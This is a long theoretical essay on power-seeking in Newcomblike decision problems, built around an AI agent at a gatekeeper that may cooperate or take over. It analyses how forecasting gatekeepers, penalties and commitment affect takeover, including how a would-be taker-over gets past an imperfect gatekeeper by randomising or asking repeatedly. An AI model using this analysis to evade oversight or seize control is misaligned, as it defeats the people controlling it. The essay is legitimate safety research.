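One lemma of Turner and colleagues connects optimal options with optimal actions. Its proof takes a policy whose visit distribution is optimal from the starting state, keeps the policy's actions in the states it visits, and substitutes optimal actions in all other states. This substitution can't affect the visits in an MDP, but it can at the gate. An agent that asks to enter but would take over never gets inside, so under the lemma's proof we could replace its behaviour there with cooperation. The gatekeeper would then admit it, changing the outcome from O to C.

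The proof about keeping options open similarly assumes that if the agent can't return to a state after leaving it, the policy's choice in that state has no effect on what happens afterwards. In an NDP, people inside the building could still treat two agents differently if one always asks to enter and the other asks half the time, even though neither will return to the door.

Turner and colleagues also define an optimal policy as one that is best from every starting state. But as Bell and colleagues observe, the best policy in an NDP depends on where the agent starts. For example, an agent that ranks T above C and C above O does best with a policy that cooperates if it starts at the door, and with one that takes over if it starts inside. No policy is best from both places, so under this definition the agent has no optimal policy.

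This matters for POWER because one step in its proof replaces the average of the best values from each state with the best average value a single policy can achieve. Suppose T, C and O are worth 10, 5 and 0, and the agent is equally likely to start at the door or inside. Its best value is 5 from the door and 10 from inside, which averages 7.5. But a deterministic policy that asks and cooperates gets 5 from either place, while one that takes over gets 0 from the door and 10 from inside. Both policies average 5, which is the most any deterministic policy can achieve.

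POWER therefore needs a new definition. With independent uniform rewards, the inside of the building has POWER 2/3, which is correct for an agent that starts there. But an agent that had to get past a perfect forecaster can only go on to C, which is worth 1/2 on average. The obvious repair is to define POWER only for the starting point, as the average over reward functions of the best value the agent can obtain by picking its whole policy before the forecaster reacts. In the long run, the door then has POWER 3/4 (the mean of the largest of three draws) if anyone may enter, and 2/3 (the mean of the largest of two) with a perfect gatekeeper.

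The swapping argument applies to this new quantity. But we can no longer compare actions by the POWER of the states they lead to, because a state's POWER now depends on how the agent reached it.

The failure of the Bellman equation matters less. Turner and colleagues use the equation to show that if an option is uniquely best for some reward function at one discount rate, then the same is true at every other discount rate between 0 and 1. The strict versions of their results, which say that the opposite tendency does not hold, rely on this step, but the weak versions don't. To prove the strict versions in an NDP, we would have to check each discount rate separately.

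Randomised policies are harder to handle. Turner and colleagues consider only deterministic policies. This restriction doesn't lower the best achievable return in an MDP, but in Death in Damascus it excludes the optimal policy, which is an even mixture. If we include randomised policies, the sets of options become infinite, but the weak inequalities still hold as long as each set has a best member, as it does in the continuous NDPs of Bell and colleagues.

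However, a policy that mixes $a$ and $a'$ at the starting state belongs to neither $F_a$ nor $F_{a'}$, and it may do better than every policy in both sets. In the Damascus example, every policy in the sets for "stay" and "flee" leads to certain death. Comparing the two sets is valid, but it does not determine what the best policy does.

### When rewards depend on the policy too

If rewards can also depend on the policy without restriction, any policy can receive any reward. We should then permute rewards among policies instead of states.

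With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, $|A|^{|S|-1}$ deterministic policies take each action in a given state. We can therefore pair each policy that takes $a$ in that state with the otherwise identical policy that takes $a'$. Exchanging the rewards within every pair turns a ranking that favours $a$ into one that favours $a'$, and vice versa, so the two actions are best equally often.

In the building, the four deterministic policies have 24 possible rankings. The top policy asks to enter in 12 of them and stays out in the other 12. The count is tied even though both policies that stay out lead to the same place, and it would stay tied if there were a hundred more outcomes inside. The theorem is true here, but it doesn't show that more rankings favor entering than staying out.

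This case is extreme, since it includes environments that reward an agent for staying out only if it would have taken over inside. Bell and colleagues think that most real situations are only partly Newcomblike. For example, most of what surrounds a self-driving car responds to what the car does and not directly to its policy. A more realistic model would keep the ordinary rewards of states and add a cost for certain dispositions:

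$$\text{value of } \pi = f^{\pi} \cdot r - k(\pi)$$

Here $k(\pi)$ is fixed, so it stays with the policy when we swap rewards among states. The swapping argument still works if each copied option costs no more than the original. What if the copy costs more, but by at most $\delta$? Let $V_N(r)$ and $V_W(r)$ be the best values behind the narrow and wide actions after costs, and suppose that the narrow action is better by more than $2\delta$. Then

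$$V_W(\phi r) \;\ge\; V_N(r) - \delta \;>\; V_W(r) + \delta \;\ge\; V_N(\phi r)$$

So the wide action is better under the swapped rewards. Every reward function that favours the narrow action by more than $2\delta$ still has its own partner that favours the wide one. A small penalty can therefore change the count only among reward functions under which the two actions have nearly equal value, though a large enough penalty can overturn the overall tendency to favour the wide action.

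### Counting goals at the gate

The six ways of assigning rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes show how much changes in practice. The agent doesn't randomise. It chooses the policy that is best as judged at the door and keeps to it once inside. The last column is for a gatekeeper who forecasts correctly 90% of the time and whose refusals carry no penalty.

| Ranking | Door open to anyone | Perfect gatekeeper | 90% accurate gatekeeper |
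|---|---|---|---|
| T > C > O | Takes over | Cooperates | Asks, would cooperate |
| T > O > C | Takes over | Ends at O | Asks, would take over |
| C > T > O | Cooperates | Cooperates | Asks, would cooperate |
| C > O > T | Cooperates | Cooperates | Asks, would cooperate |
| O > T > C | Stays out | Ends at O | Stays out |
| O > C > T | Stays out | Ends at O | Stays out |

With an open door, the agent ends up inside for four rankings and takes over for two. With a perfect gatekeeper, it ends up inside for three and never takes over. The gatekeeper result follows from the swapping argument once we list the outcomes correctly, because only O and C are available and each ranks above the other equally often.

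A gatekeeper that forecasts perfectly prevents takeovers, but asking to enter still never leaves an agent worse off than staying out. An agent that prefers O to C can ask while being disposed to take over. The gatekeeper turns it away, and it gets O, as it would have by staying out. Asking is therefore strictly better than staying out for three rankings and equally good for the other three. With an open door, by contrast, going in is strictly worse for two rankings.

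The result also relies on the agent keeping to its policy. Suppose instead that, once inside, the agent will take over if it ranks T above C, whatever it planned at the door. A perfect gatekeeper foresees this and refuses to let it in. The agent then gets in only under the two rankings that put C first.

If the agent can randomise, the number of goals that favour asking goes back up. Recall the gatekeeper who runs one copy of the agent and admits it if the copy cooperates. For an agent that would cooperate with probability $c$, the gain from asking rather than staying out is

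$$c\,\big[(T - O) - c\,(T - C)\big]$$

If T is worth more than O, this is positive for small enough $c$. If C is worth more than O, it is positive at $c = 1$. Asking is therefore strictly best for four of the six rankings, as with an open door.

Only the agent that ranks T first and C last ever takes over. It chooses $c = 1/4$, which gives it a 3/16 chance of taking over each time it meets the gatekeeper. Averaged over all six rankings, the chance of a takeover is 1/32, still much lower than the 1/3 chance when anyone may enter.

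### Forecasts that can be wrong

Real forecasters make mistakes even about agents that don't randomise. Suppose the gatekeeper forecasts what the agent would do inside correctly with probability $p$, whichever disposition it has, and refusal is still free. The agent's policies then have these values:

- Stay out: $O$
- Ask, and cooperate if admitted: $O + p\,(C - O)$
- Ask, and take over if admitted: $O + (1-p)(T - O)$

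If $p$ is between 0 and 1, at least one of the policies that ask is strictly better than staying out whenever C or T is worth more than O. This is true for four of the six rankings, whether the accuracy is 50% or 99.9%. In the version with a hundred ways to take over, any chance of error raises the proportion from a half back to 101 in 102.

The theorem about long-run outcomes doesn't cover this case, because it needs an option after asking that leads to C or T for certain, as staying out leads to O for certain. Here every request might be refused. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make their similarity condition hard to satisfy. The count still holds because refusals that carry no penalty shrink the gain from asking without changing its sign. Turner and Tadepalli's retargetability condition also holds, because giving O's reward to C or to T moves the agent from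 staying out to asking.

The number of rankings tells us which agents will try, but not how often they succeed. For that, let O, C and T be independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Taking over is the best policy if $(1-p)(T-O)$ is greater than both 0 and $p\,(C-O)$. For $p$ of at least 1/2, the probability of this is

$$\frac{1}{6} + \frac{1}{3} \cdot \frac{1-p}{2p} = \frac{1}{6p}$$

The 1/6 comes from agents that rank T above O and O above C. They gain nothing from cooperating, so they aim to take over however small the chance of admission. The other term comes from the third of agents that rank O last. Such an agent aims to take over only if $C - O$ is less than $(1-p)/p$ times $T - O$.

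| Accuracy $p$ | Taking over is the best policy | The agent aims to take over and gets in |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| 0.9 | 0.185 | 0.019 |
| 0.99 | 0.168 | 0.002 |

Better forecasting keeps out nearly all the agents that would take over, but after the first improvement it barely changes how many such agents there are. The middle column can't fall below 1/6, because these agents have nothing to lose by trying to take over.

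This would become a serious weakness if agents could ask again. Suppose that a refused agent returns to the door instead of staying at O for good, and that the gatekeeper's errors are independent across attempts. At 99% accuracy, an agent that would take over has a 63% chance of getting in within a hundred attempts. With unlimited attempts and no discounting, every agent that keeps asking eventually gets in, and the results are the same as with an open door.

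### When refusal has a price

Now suppose that each refusal costs the agent $k$, on the same scale from 0 to 1, and that the agent can ask only once. A policy of taking over pays this cost with probability $p$, so it beats staying out only if

$$T - O > k \cdot \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If $k = 0.1$ and $p = 0.9$, then T must exceed O by more than 0.9, which has probability 0.005 for independent uniform utilities. Taking over is the best policy only if it also beats cooperating, and the probability that both conditions hold is about 0.00024. With $k = 0$ and the same $p$, this last probability was 0.185.

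The penalty barely affects agents that would cooperate, since the gatekeeper rarely refuses them. Asking and cooperating beats staying out if C exceeds O by more than 0.011. This has probability 0.489, compared with 0.5 when refusal carries no penalty.

Accuracy and the penalty have to work together. The probability that taking over beats staying out is as follows:

| Cost of refusal | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.9$ | $p = 0.99$ |
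|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.01 | 0.490 | 0.414 | 0.00005 |
| 0.1 | 0.405 | 0.005 | 0 |

When refusal carries no penalty, the gatekeeper's accuracy does not affect this comparison. When the gatekeeper is only guessing, a penalty of 0.1 deters few agents that would take over, and it falls equally on those that would cooperate. But at 99% accuracy, a penalty of about 0.01 is enough to make staying out at least as good as taking over for every agent whose utilities lie between 0 and 1.

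Having more ways to take over still helps the agent, but only up to a point. For $k = 0.1$ and $p = 0.9$, the probability that some way of taking over beats staying out rises from 0.005 with one way to 0.090 with a hundred, because the best of a hundred is usually worth nearly 1. The probability can't exceed 0.1 however many ways there are, because taking over is worth the risk only if O is worth less than 0.1.

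All these figures depend on the penalty being a reasonable fraction of what the agent could gain. If T were uniform between 0 and 10 while O and C stayed between 0 and 1, the probability that taking over is better than staying out would be 0.86 with the same accuracy and penalty.

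## When an agent gains by giving up options and when it gains by keeping them

An agent that wants to be let into the building can be worse off if it is able to take over, because a gatekeeper who foresees the takeover will turn it away before it can use that ability.

The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described the same effect among people who haggle, where "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Suppose that a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, that the seller knows this, and that the seller would take $16,000 if he had to. The buyer gains little by announcing that he won't go above $16,000, because both of them know he would. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, so he would walk away. The seller can see this and does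 best to accept $16,000.

The bet works only if the seller knows about it and can't get it cancelled. Schelling points out that the seller could offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer. If the seller has also bound himself to take no less than $19,000, there is no sale.

Promises rely on the same power. Textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. Without that right, nobody would lend the corporation money or sign a contract with it. Schelling's example of a kidnapper shows what happens when people lack this power. The kidnapper would like to let his prisoner go but fears that she will inform on him. Both would gain if she could make herself unable to inform, but they may find no way to arrange it.

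Derek Parfit's hitchhiker, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), has a similar problem. He is stuck in the desert, and a driver will take him to town only if she expects him to pay her on arrival. Once he is in town he has nothing to gain by paying, and she is good at predicting what people will do. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) values the risk of dying in the desert at a loss of $1,000,000. An agent that wouldn't pay expects to lose $700,000 if the driver leaves it behind 70% of the time. If the fare is $1,000 and she is equally good at recognising agents that would pay, those agents expect to lose only $300,700. With these stakes, an agent does better by being disposed to pay whenever the driver's accuracy exceeds about 50.03%.

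The argument that an option X harms an agent needs four premises:

- Other people forecast whether the agent would use X, and they act on the forecast first.
- If the agent has X, it will use X when the time comes.
- Their reaction leaves the agent worse off than it would be without X.
- They can tell whether the agent has X, and would react differently if it didn't.

In an MDP, nobody reacts to a forecast of the policy, so the argument doesn't apply. Whether the reaction hurts the agent depends on its goal. An agent that prefers O to C loses nothing when the gatekeeper refuses it. Schelling spends much of his essay on the practical matter of whether others can see that an option is gone. Philosophers have mostly argued about whether the agent must use the option when the time comes. David Gauthier thought a rational agent need not.

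### Gauthier and readable dispositions

Gauthier's lecture *The Incompleat Egoist* (1983) distinguished parametric choice, in which the agent treats its environment as fixed in relation to its choice, from strategic choice, in which the environment responds to the agent as a chooser. Suppose Jane wants to go to a party only if Brian stays away. Her choice is parametric if Brian will go unless his father needs him to deliver pizza. It is strategic if Brian wants to go only if she does, and decides by guessing what she will do. Gauthier argued that maximising one's own utility with every act works in parametric choice but fails in strategic choice.

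Gauthier's distinction between parametric and strategic choice is close to the one between an MDP and an NDP, and it doesn't depend on whether other people are present. A perfectly competitive market has many people in it, but Gauthier counts it as parametric because each buyer takes prices as given.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser does whatever is best for it at the time. A constrained maximiser cooperates with others of its own kind, even when it could gain by cheating them. He assumed that people are translucent, meaning others can read their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly.

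How readable must they be? Take a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does. Let it pay each player 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose a share $r$ of the population are constrained maximisers. Two of them recognise each other and cooperate with probability $p$, and otherwise both defect. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, it mistakes the other for one of its own kind and cooperates with probability $q$. The average payoffs are then

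$$\text{constrained: } 1 + rp - (1-r)q \qquad \text{straightforward: } 1 + 2rq$$

The constrained disposition earns more if $p/q > 1 + 1/r$. If half the population is constrained, its members must recognise each other more than three times as often as straightforward maximisers fool them. If only a tenth is constrained, the ratio must exceed eleven. Whether a readable disposition to cooperate benefits an agent therefore depends on how well people read each other and how many others share the disposition.

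### Extra actions can't hurt an agent that keeps to its policy

Suppose that an agent can adopt any policy and keep to it, and that the environment reacts only to the policy. Then giving the agent more actions never lowers the best value it can obtain. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies it could adopt before and $\Pi^+$ the set it can adopt now. Every old policy is still available, as the policy that does what it did before and never takes a new action. The environment reacts to it as before, so it earns what it did before. Therefore

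$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi^+} V(\pi) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi} V(\pi)$$

The proof applies Tarsney's inclusion step to whole policies instead of branches. It holds however strongly transitions and rewards depend on the policy, so it covers Newcomb's problem and any gatekeeper who reads only policies. New actions may lead to new states that the old policies don't cover, and a forecaster might care what the agent would do there. The proof therefore requires that each old policy can be extended to these states in at least one way that leaves the forecaster's reaction unchanged.

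So an option can hurt an agent only if the environment reacts to the option itself, as the gatekeeper who scans for tools does, or if the agent can't keep to a policy.

To see the difference, let a perfect gatekeeper meet two agents that don't randomise. One does whatever is best once inside. The other picks the best policy at the door and keeps to it. The table shows where each ends up, with and without the ability to take over:

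| Ranking | Does what is best inside, has T | Does what is best inside, T deleted | Keeps to its policy, with or without T |
|---|---|---|---|
| T > C > O | O | C | C |
| T > O > C | O | O | O |
| C > T > O | C | C | C |
| C > O > T | C | C | C |
| O > T > C | O | O | O |
| O > C > T | O | O | O |

Deleting T helps the agent that does what is best inside in one ranking and harms it in none. In that ranking, the agent would be willing to accept some loss to discard T where the gatekeeper would see. Deleting T changes nothing for the agent that keeps to its policy. If the door were open, deleting T would harm both agents in the two rankings that put T first.

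The share of rankings for which the agent gains rises above one in six as the number of ways to take over grows. Suppose there are a hundred, and the agent can discard all of them at once. It gains if it prefers C to O and at least one takeover to C, which is true for 50 of every 102 rankings, or 49%. Having many takeover outcomes makes entering attractive when the door is open, but here it gives the agent more reason to disarm. Discarding only one particular takeover rarely helps, because the agent gains only if that takeover ranks first and C second, which is true for one ranking in 10,302.

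A gatekeeper who makes mistakes can give even a policy-keeping agent a reason to give up the option of taking over, because she may trust an agent that can't take over more than one she predicts won't. Suppose she is right 90% of the time about agents that could take over, but always admits an agent that clearly can't. With rewards of 10, 5 and 0, deleting T then helps the policy-keeping agent if it ranks C first or has the ranking T > C > O, because she no longer turns it away by mistake. Deleting T harms the agent if its ranking is T > O > C, because it loses a 10% chance of being admitted by mistake and taking over. The theorem doesn't apply here because the gatekeeper treats a policy of cooperating differently depending on whether the agent could take over instead.

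### Can the agent keep to its policy?

The philosopher Gregory Kavka illustrated the difficulty in 1983 with his toxin puzzle. At midnight, a wealthy scholar will put a million dollars in your bank account if he believes you intend to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make you miserable for a day but do no lasting harm. The scholar is very good at reading intentions, and what you do in the morning doesn't affect the money. The puzzle is whether you can intend tonight to drink the toxin if you know that by morning you will have no reason to.

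Four accounts of rational choice give different answers to this kind of question. Each has a case in its favour.

**Causal decision theory.** The agent chooses the act with the best consequences, taking as given whatever the act can't affect. Once an agent that ranks T first is inside the building, it can't affect the gatekeeper's forecast, so it takes over. For the same reason, it takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and leaves the driver unpaid. The main argument for the theory is that the contents of the boxes are already settled, and taking both yields more than taking one whatever they contain. Before the gatekeeper makes her forecast, though, the agent can foresee that it would take over, so it would give up T or pay somebody to restrain it, because doing so would cause her to let it in.

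Under **evidential decision theory**, an agent chooses the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. One-boxing is excellent news about the opaque box, so the agent one-boxes, and defenders of the theory point out that one-boxers tend to get rich. But an act can't be news about something the agent already knows. The hitchhiker in town knows that the driver rescued him, so he doesn't pay. An agent inside the building knows that the gatekeeper let it in, so it takes over if it ranks T first. Critics also object that the theory can lead an agent to avoid harmless acts. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, and smoking itself does no damage. On the usual reading, an evidential agent still refuses to smoke, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion.

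**Functional decision theory.** *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. The agent asks which output would give the best outcome. Since a good predictor must work out the same function, the hitchhiker pays and an agent that ranks T above C and C above O cooperates inside. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that their theory earns more than causal decision theory in Newcomb's problem, more than evidential decision theory in the smoking lesion problem, and more than both in Parfit's hitchhiker. The theory's weak point is that it needs an account of what would follow if a function had a different output from its actual one, and there is no accepted account of this. William MacAskill also objected that a predictor may go by superficial cues, such as where somebody comes from, in which case it isn't clear that the predictor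 is working out the agent's function.

**Resolute choice.** *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (McClennen, 1988) discusses Gauthier's argument alongside McClennen's own idea of resoluteness. A resolute agent carries out a plan because it has adopted that plan. McClennen contrasts it with a sophisticated agent, which predicts its own later choices and considers only the plans it would follow anyway. A resolute agent needn't believe that its act influences the forecast or provides evidence about it. The argument for resoluteness is that the agent does better by its own standards, without needing locks and ropes to hold it to its plan.

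Gauthier gives a similar defence. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he imagines that you could have yourself strapped to a couch overnight, with a tube in your mouth that will deliver the toxin at eight. Most people would accept this for a million dollars. But if it is rational to accept a bad night as well as a bad day, Gauthier argues, it must be rational simply to make up your mind and drink. He thinks we should judge a way of deliberating by everything that follows from having it, including the offers and assurances it makes possible. On this view, an assurance is worth keeping if keeping it leaves the agent better off than giving no assurance would have.

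Parfit agreed that such a disposition can be worth acquiring but denied that acting on it is therefore rational. He adapted a case from Schelling in *Reasons and Persons* and returned to it in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001). A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber sees that threats are now pointless. Taking the drug was rational. But while it lasts, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, and it is hard to believe that burning them is rational merely because being insane is useful.

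Parfit also reports Shelly Kagan's objection to Gauthier's original argument. Gauthier began with the standard view that a rational act is the one expected to be best for the agent, and argued that, on this view, agents would benefit from believing his own theory instead. The objection is that Gauthier's theory is false if the standard view is true, and if the standard view is false, its implications for what we should believe don't matter.

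MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, considers two things a disposition to cooperate might be. If it is a mechanism that makes the agent cooperate regardless of what the agent wants at the time, the agent isn't acting voluntarily. If it is a new preference for cooperating with like-minded agents, cooperation needs no constraint, because the agent is just doing what it now most wants. MacIntosh adds that an agent that could drop the disposition after it had served its purpose would have good reason to do so.

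In the building, MacIntosh's mechanism amounts to deleting T, and the new preference amounts to moving C to the top of the ranking. If these are the only possibilities, no rational agent with fixed goals fits the last column of the table. But the theorem about extra actions doesn't require the agent to be rational at every moment. A program that always cooperates inside the building keeps to its policy in the relevant sense, whether or not its choice is rational. What trained agents do is a separate question.

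### Are these problems fair?

Functional agents would earn more than causal agents in Newcomb's problem, but this may not mean that they choose better. Gibbard and Harper argued that a predictor who rewards irrational people will make them rich, and David Lewis made a similar argument in 1981. On their view, the one-boxer is richer because she got a better offer, and she would have had another thousand dollars if she had taken both boxes.

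Defenders of functional decision theory agree that some problems are unfair. If a predictor fined anyone who used a particular decision theory, the fines would not be evidence about the theory's merits. But these defenders say Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor responds only to what the agent chooses, not how it reaches that choice, so any agent can get the million by being one that takes a single box.

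This standard of fairness nearly matches the condition in the theorem about extra actions, which lets payoffs depend on the agent's policy but not separately on its options. The standard doesn't resolve the dispute, because causal decision theorists can accept that the problem is fair in this sense and that one-boxing is the better policy. They deny that every act in the best policy must be rational when the time comes to perform it. The two sides disagree about what to call rational, but both can use the same table to predict which agents would want to get rid of T.

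### Chicken and moving first

Prediction can also reward an agent for keeping dangerous options. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and each must swerve or go straight. The agent's payoff comes first:

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent swerves** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Agent goes straight** | 3, 1 | −100, −100 |

Suppose the other driver can read the agent's policy and responds in whatever way is best for her. If the agent always goes straight, she swerves and it gets 3. If it always swerves, she goes straight and it gets 1. So an agent that lost the ability to go straight, and that she knew would always yield, would lose 2. (Human drivers could take advantage of a cautious self-driving car in this way.)

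Losing the ability to swerve, by contrast, can raise the agent's payoff. Suppose the agent would swerve if it saw the other driver holding her course. If she knows this, she goes straight and the agent gets 1. If the agent visibly breaks its steering, she has to swerve to avoid a crash, and the agent gets 3. Schelling gives the example of a driver who speeds up until he can't stop, leaving the other driver with the last chance to avoid a collision. An agent that can keep to a policy of going straight gets 3 without breaking its steering.

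This is dangerous if the other driver can misread the agent. Suppose that with probability $e$ she reacts as if the agent had the opposite policy. The expected payoff is then $3 - 103e$ for going straight and $1 + e$ for swerving, so going straight is better only if $e$ is below 1/52, or about 1.9%. The drivers also crash if both commit to going straight before either learns of the other's commitment. Schelling describes the same problem for bargainers whose binding offers cross in the post.

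A player who can commit to a strategy first, called a Stackelberg leader, gets at least as much as in any equilibrium of the game in which both players choose at once, provided the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. This is because the leader can commit to its equilibrium strategy, and the follower's equilibrium strategy is still a best reply to it. In most games, the leader doesn't have to rely on the follower to break ties, because it can remove them by changing its commitment very slightly. The leader does strictly better if some other commitment leads to a reply that gives it a higher payoff.

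When both drivers in Chicken choose at once, the game has three equilibria, worth 3, 1 and about 1.99 to the agent. If the agent commits first, it secures 3. As in Conitzer's example, the follower must see the probabilities the leader commits to but not the move the leader then picks at random. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, a player that has to reveal its move first always loses. If it can commit to even odds and hide the move it picks, it does only as well as when both players choose at once.

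### Threats need the power to carry them out

Some threats require more than moving first, because the agent must commit to a response that depends on what the other side does. In Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten*, two neighbours share the upkeep of a lane. One plans to stop contributing, expecting the other to do all the work, but the other threatens to let the lane fall apart if he stops.

Suppose the agent making the threat gets 3 if both neighbours maintain the lane, 2 if it does so alone and 0 if nobody does. Its neighbour would most like the agent to do all the work, but would rather share the work than have no lane. If the agent keeps to its threat and the neighbour can tell, he goes on contributing and the agent gets 3. If a court order prevented the agent from ever stopping, the neighbour would stop contributing and the agent would get 2, which is 1 less than it gets with the option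 to stop. But an agent that does whatever is best at the time gets 2 with or without that option, because the neighbour knows that it would go on maintaining the lane alone.

Deleting T at the gate helps the agent that does whatever is best at the time, and deleting the option to stop on the lane harms the agent that keeps to its policy. In each case, the deletion makes no difference to the other agent. So being able to commit removes a reason to give up dangerous options and adds a reason to keep them.

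If Gauthier's test for assurances is applied to threats, carrying out a threat that the neighbour has ignored is irrational, because it leaves the agent with 0 and the agent would have had 2 if it had made no threat. Gauthier argues that an agent can't sincerely make a threat if it knows that following through would be irrational. He found this embarrassing, since he had earlier defended the rationality of nuclear deterrence.

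If we compare whole policies instead, the answer depends on how often the threat works. If it works with probability $s$, the policy of threatening is worth $3s$, which is more than 2 when $s$ exceeds two thirds. Schelling observes that the more certain it is that an agent would carry out a threat, the less likely the agent is to have to. But a rare failure may be catastrophic. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka, 1978) considers a nation whose threat of nuclear retaliation will deter its rival only if it really intends to retaliate.

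Deterrence also gives the agent a reason to keep its weapons even if it never expects to use them. Schelling notes in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that one side's power to hurt is typically not reduced by the other's power to hurt in return, whereas opposing armies can cancel each other out on the battlefield.

An agent that can't keep to a policy can sometimes rely on its reputation. If it will face many more negotiations, it may lose more later by giving in today than it would lose now by standing firm. In Schelling's example, a union that bargains with many employers can credibly stake its reputation on refusing to retreat, whereas a firm with one plant and one union can't. Like the gatekeeper who checks records, the other parties react to the agent's past, so an ordinary MDP can represent the situation. The agent benefits only if it stays able to bargain again.

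The target of a threat, on the other hand, may gain by giving up options. Schelling mentions police officers who carry numbered tickets that they can't erase. Once an officer has written down the licence number, the driver gains nothing by threatening him. An agent that could keep to a policy of ignoring threats wouldn't need such devices, as long as others recognised the policy. Parfit gives an example in which someone forgets it. Two people live on a desert island, and one regularly threatens to set off a bomb in order to enslave the other. The other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. The first then briefly forgets this and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The other will ignore this threat too, even though doing so could kill them both.

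## What learning agents do when the environment responds to their policy

An agent that can pick the best policy and keep to it is never worse off for having more actions, as long as others react only to the policy. But many learning systems estimate how much reward each action yields and shift towards the actions with the highest estimates, without ever comparing whole policies. The theorems of Turner and colleagues describe optimal policies, so it matters whether such a learner can reach one. Bell and colleagues proved that in some NDPs it cannot reach an optimal policy.

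### Learning the value of actions

A value-based learner estimates the total discounted reward $Q(s,a)$ it can expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, it moves the estimate towards the reward it received plus the discounted value it currently assigns to the next state. It mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, but it also has to explore. An ε-greedy learner tries some other action with a small probability ε. A softmax learner takes each action with a probability proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\beta)$, where a lower temperature $\beta$ makes it favour the highest estimate more strongly. Both usually explore less over time.

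In an MDP, learners like these find optimal policies under standard conditions. Suppose one instead faces Newcomb's problem, with 5 in the transparent box and either 10 or nothing in the opaque one. If it initially one-boxes 90% of the time, the opaque box is full 90% of the time. One-boxing then yields 9 on average and two-boxing yields 14, so the learner starts to two-box more often. By the time it one-boxes only 10% of the time, the averages are 1 and 6. Two-boxing still looks better by 5, but the learner's overall average has fallen from 9.5 to 5.5. The learner has no estimate that connects this fall with its change of policy, so it continues until it always two-boxes and receives 5.

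### Ratifiable policies

Let $q_\pi(s,a)$ be the true expected reward from taking $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards, in an environment that already reflects $\pi$. A policy is strongly ratifiable if, in every state, it takes only actions with the highest $q_\pi$. It is weakly ratifiable if, in every state, all the actions it takes have the same $q_\pi$, even if other actions have a higher one. The word "ratifiable" comes from philosophers who hold that a rational decision must select acts that are still best given that decision.

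Theorem 2 of Bell and colleagues assumes that, in the limit, the learner takes only the actions with the highest estimated values, and that these estimates approach the true values if its policy converges. Any policy it converges to is then strongly ratifiable in the states it visits infinitely often. If another action had a higher value under the final policy, the estimates would eventually reflect this and the learner would switch. The standard algorithms Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA satisfy the assumption about estimates in continuous NDPs if they store a separate estimate for each state-action pair, explore forever and use suitable learning rates.

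According to Theorem 3, every continuous NDP has a strongly ratifiable policy. A discontinuous NDP may not have one. Suppose you can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes to Damascus if you are at least 50% likely to stay and to Aleppo otherwise. If your probability of staying is at least 50%, fleeing is better, but you sometimes stay. If it is lower, staying is better, but you usually flee. So no policy is ratifiable.

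Even where ratifiable policies exist, they may be poor. In Newcomb's problem, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to two-box every time. Bell and colleagues also describe a coordination game in which the other player's action comes from the same policy as the agent's. Each player gets 2 if both choose $a$, 1 if both choose $b$, and nothing if their choices differ. Always choosing $a$, always choosing $b$, and choosing $a$ with probability 1/3 are all ratifiable. A learner that begins by choosing $b$ most of the time can get stuck on $b$, with half the possible reward.

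Theorem 5 is about learners that stop exploring. Their estimates need to be accurate only for actions they keep taking, so the limit policy need only be weakly ratifiable. Every deterministic policy is weakly ratifiable, because it takes a single action in each state. A learner that one-boxes from the start and never tries two-boxing can therefore keep getting a reward of 10. But even this weaker condition excludes some optimal policies. Suppose a policy takes $a_1$ with probability $q$, the reward for $a_2$ is $-100(q - 1/2)^2$, and the reward for $a_1$ is always 1 higher. The best policy takes $a_1$ with probability 101/200, because beyond that point the penalty for moving away from an even mixture grows faster than the gain from taking $a_1$ more often. A value-based learner can't settle on this policy, since it would learn that $a_1$ gives a higher reward and take it more often.

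### A learner at the gate

The same reasoning applies to the gatekeeper who runs one copy of the agent and admits the agent if the copy cooperates. Suppose the agent values T at 10, C at 5 and O at 0. Once it is inside, taking over yields 10 and cooperating yields 5, whatever its policy, so a strongly ratifiable policy must take over there.

Suppose a learner begins by choosing at random once inside. If it asks to enter, it gets in half the time, and its average reward is 3.75 per attempt. It soon learns that T gives a higher reward than C, so it cooperates less. By the time it cooperates one time in ten, its average reward has fallen to 0.95, and the average keeps falling towards 0. Always cooperating would have earned it 5 per attempt. The learner still asks to enter because its remaining exploration occasionally gets it in, and staying out gives no reward.

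The learner behaves like the earlier agent that does whatever is best once inside, and it has the same reason to disarm. If it can visibly throw away its tool for taking over, it earns 5 without the tool and less with it, so it learns to value disarming more highly. As long as the learner keeps exploring, it can settle on cooperation only by making takeover impossible.

Whether the tool helps still depends on the learner's goal. If T is worth 10, O is worth 5 and C is worth 0, the learner does slightly better with the tool because an occasional admission raises its average above 5.

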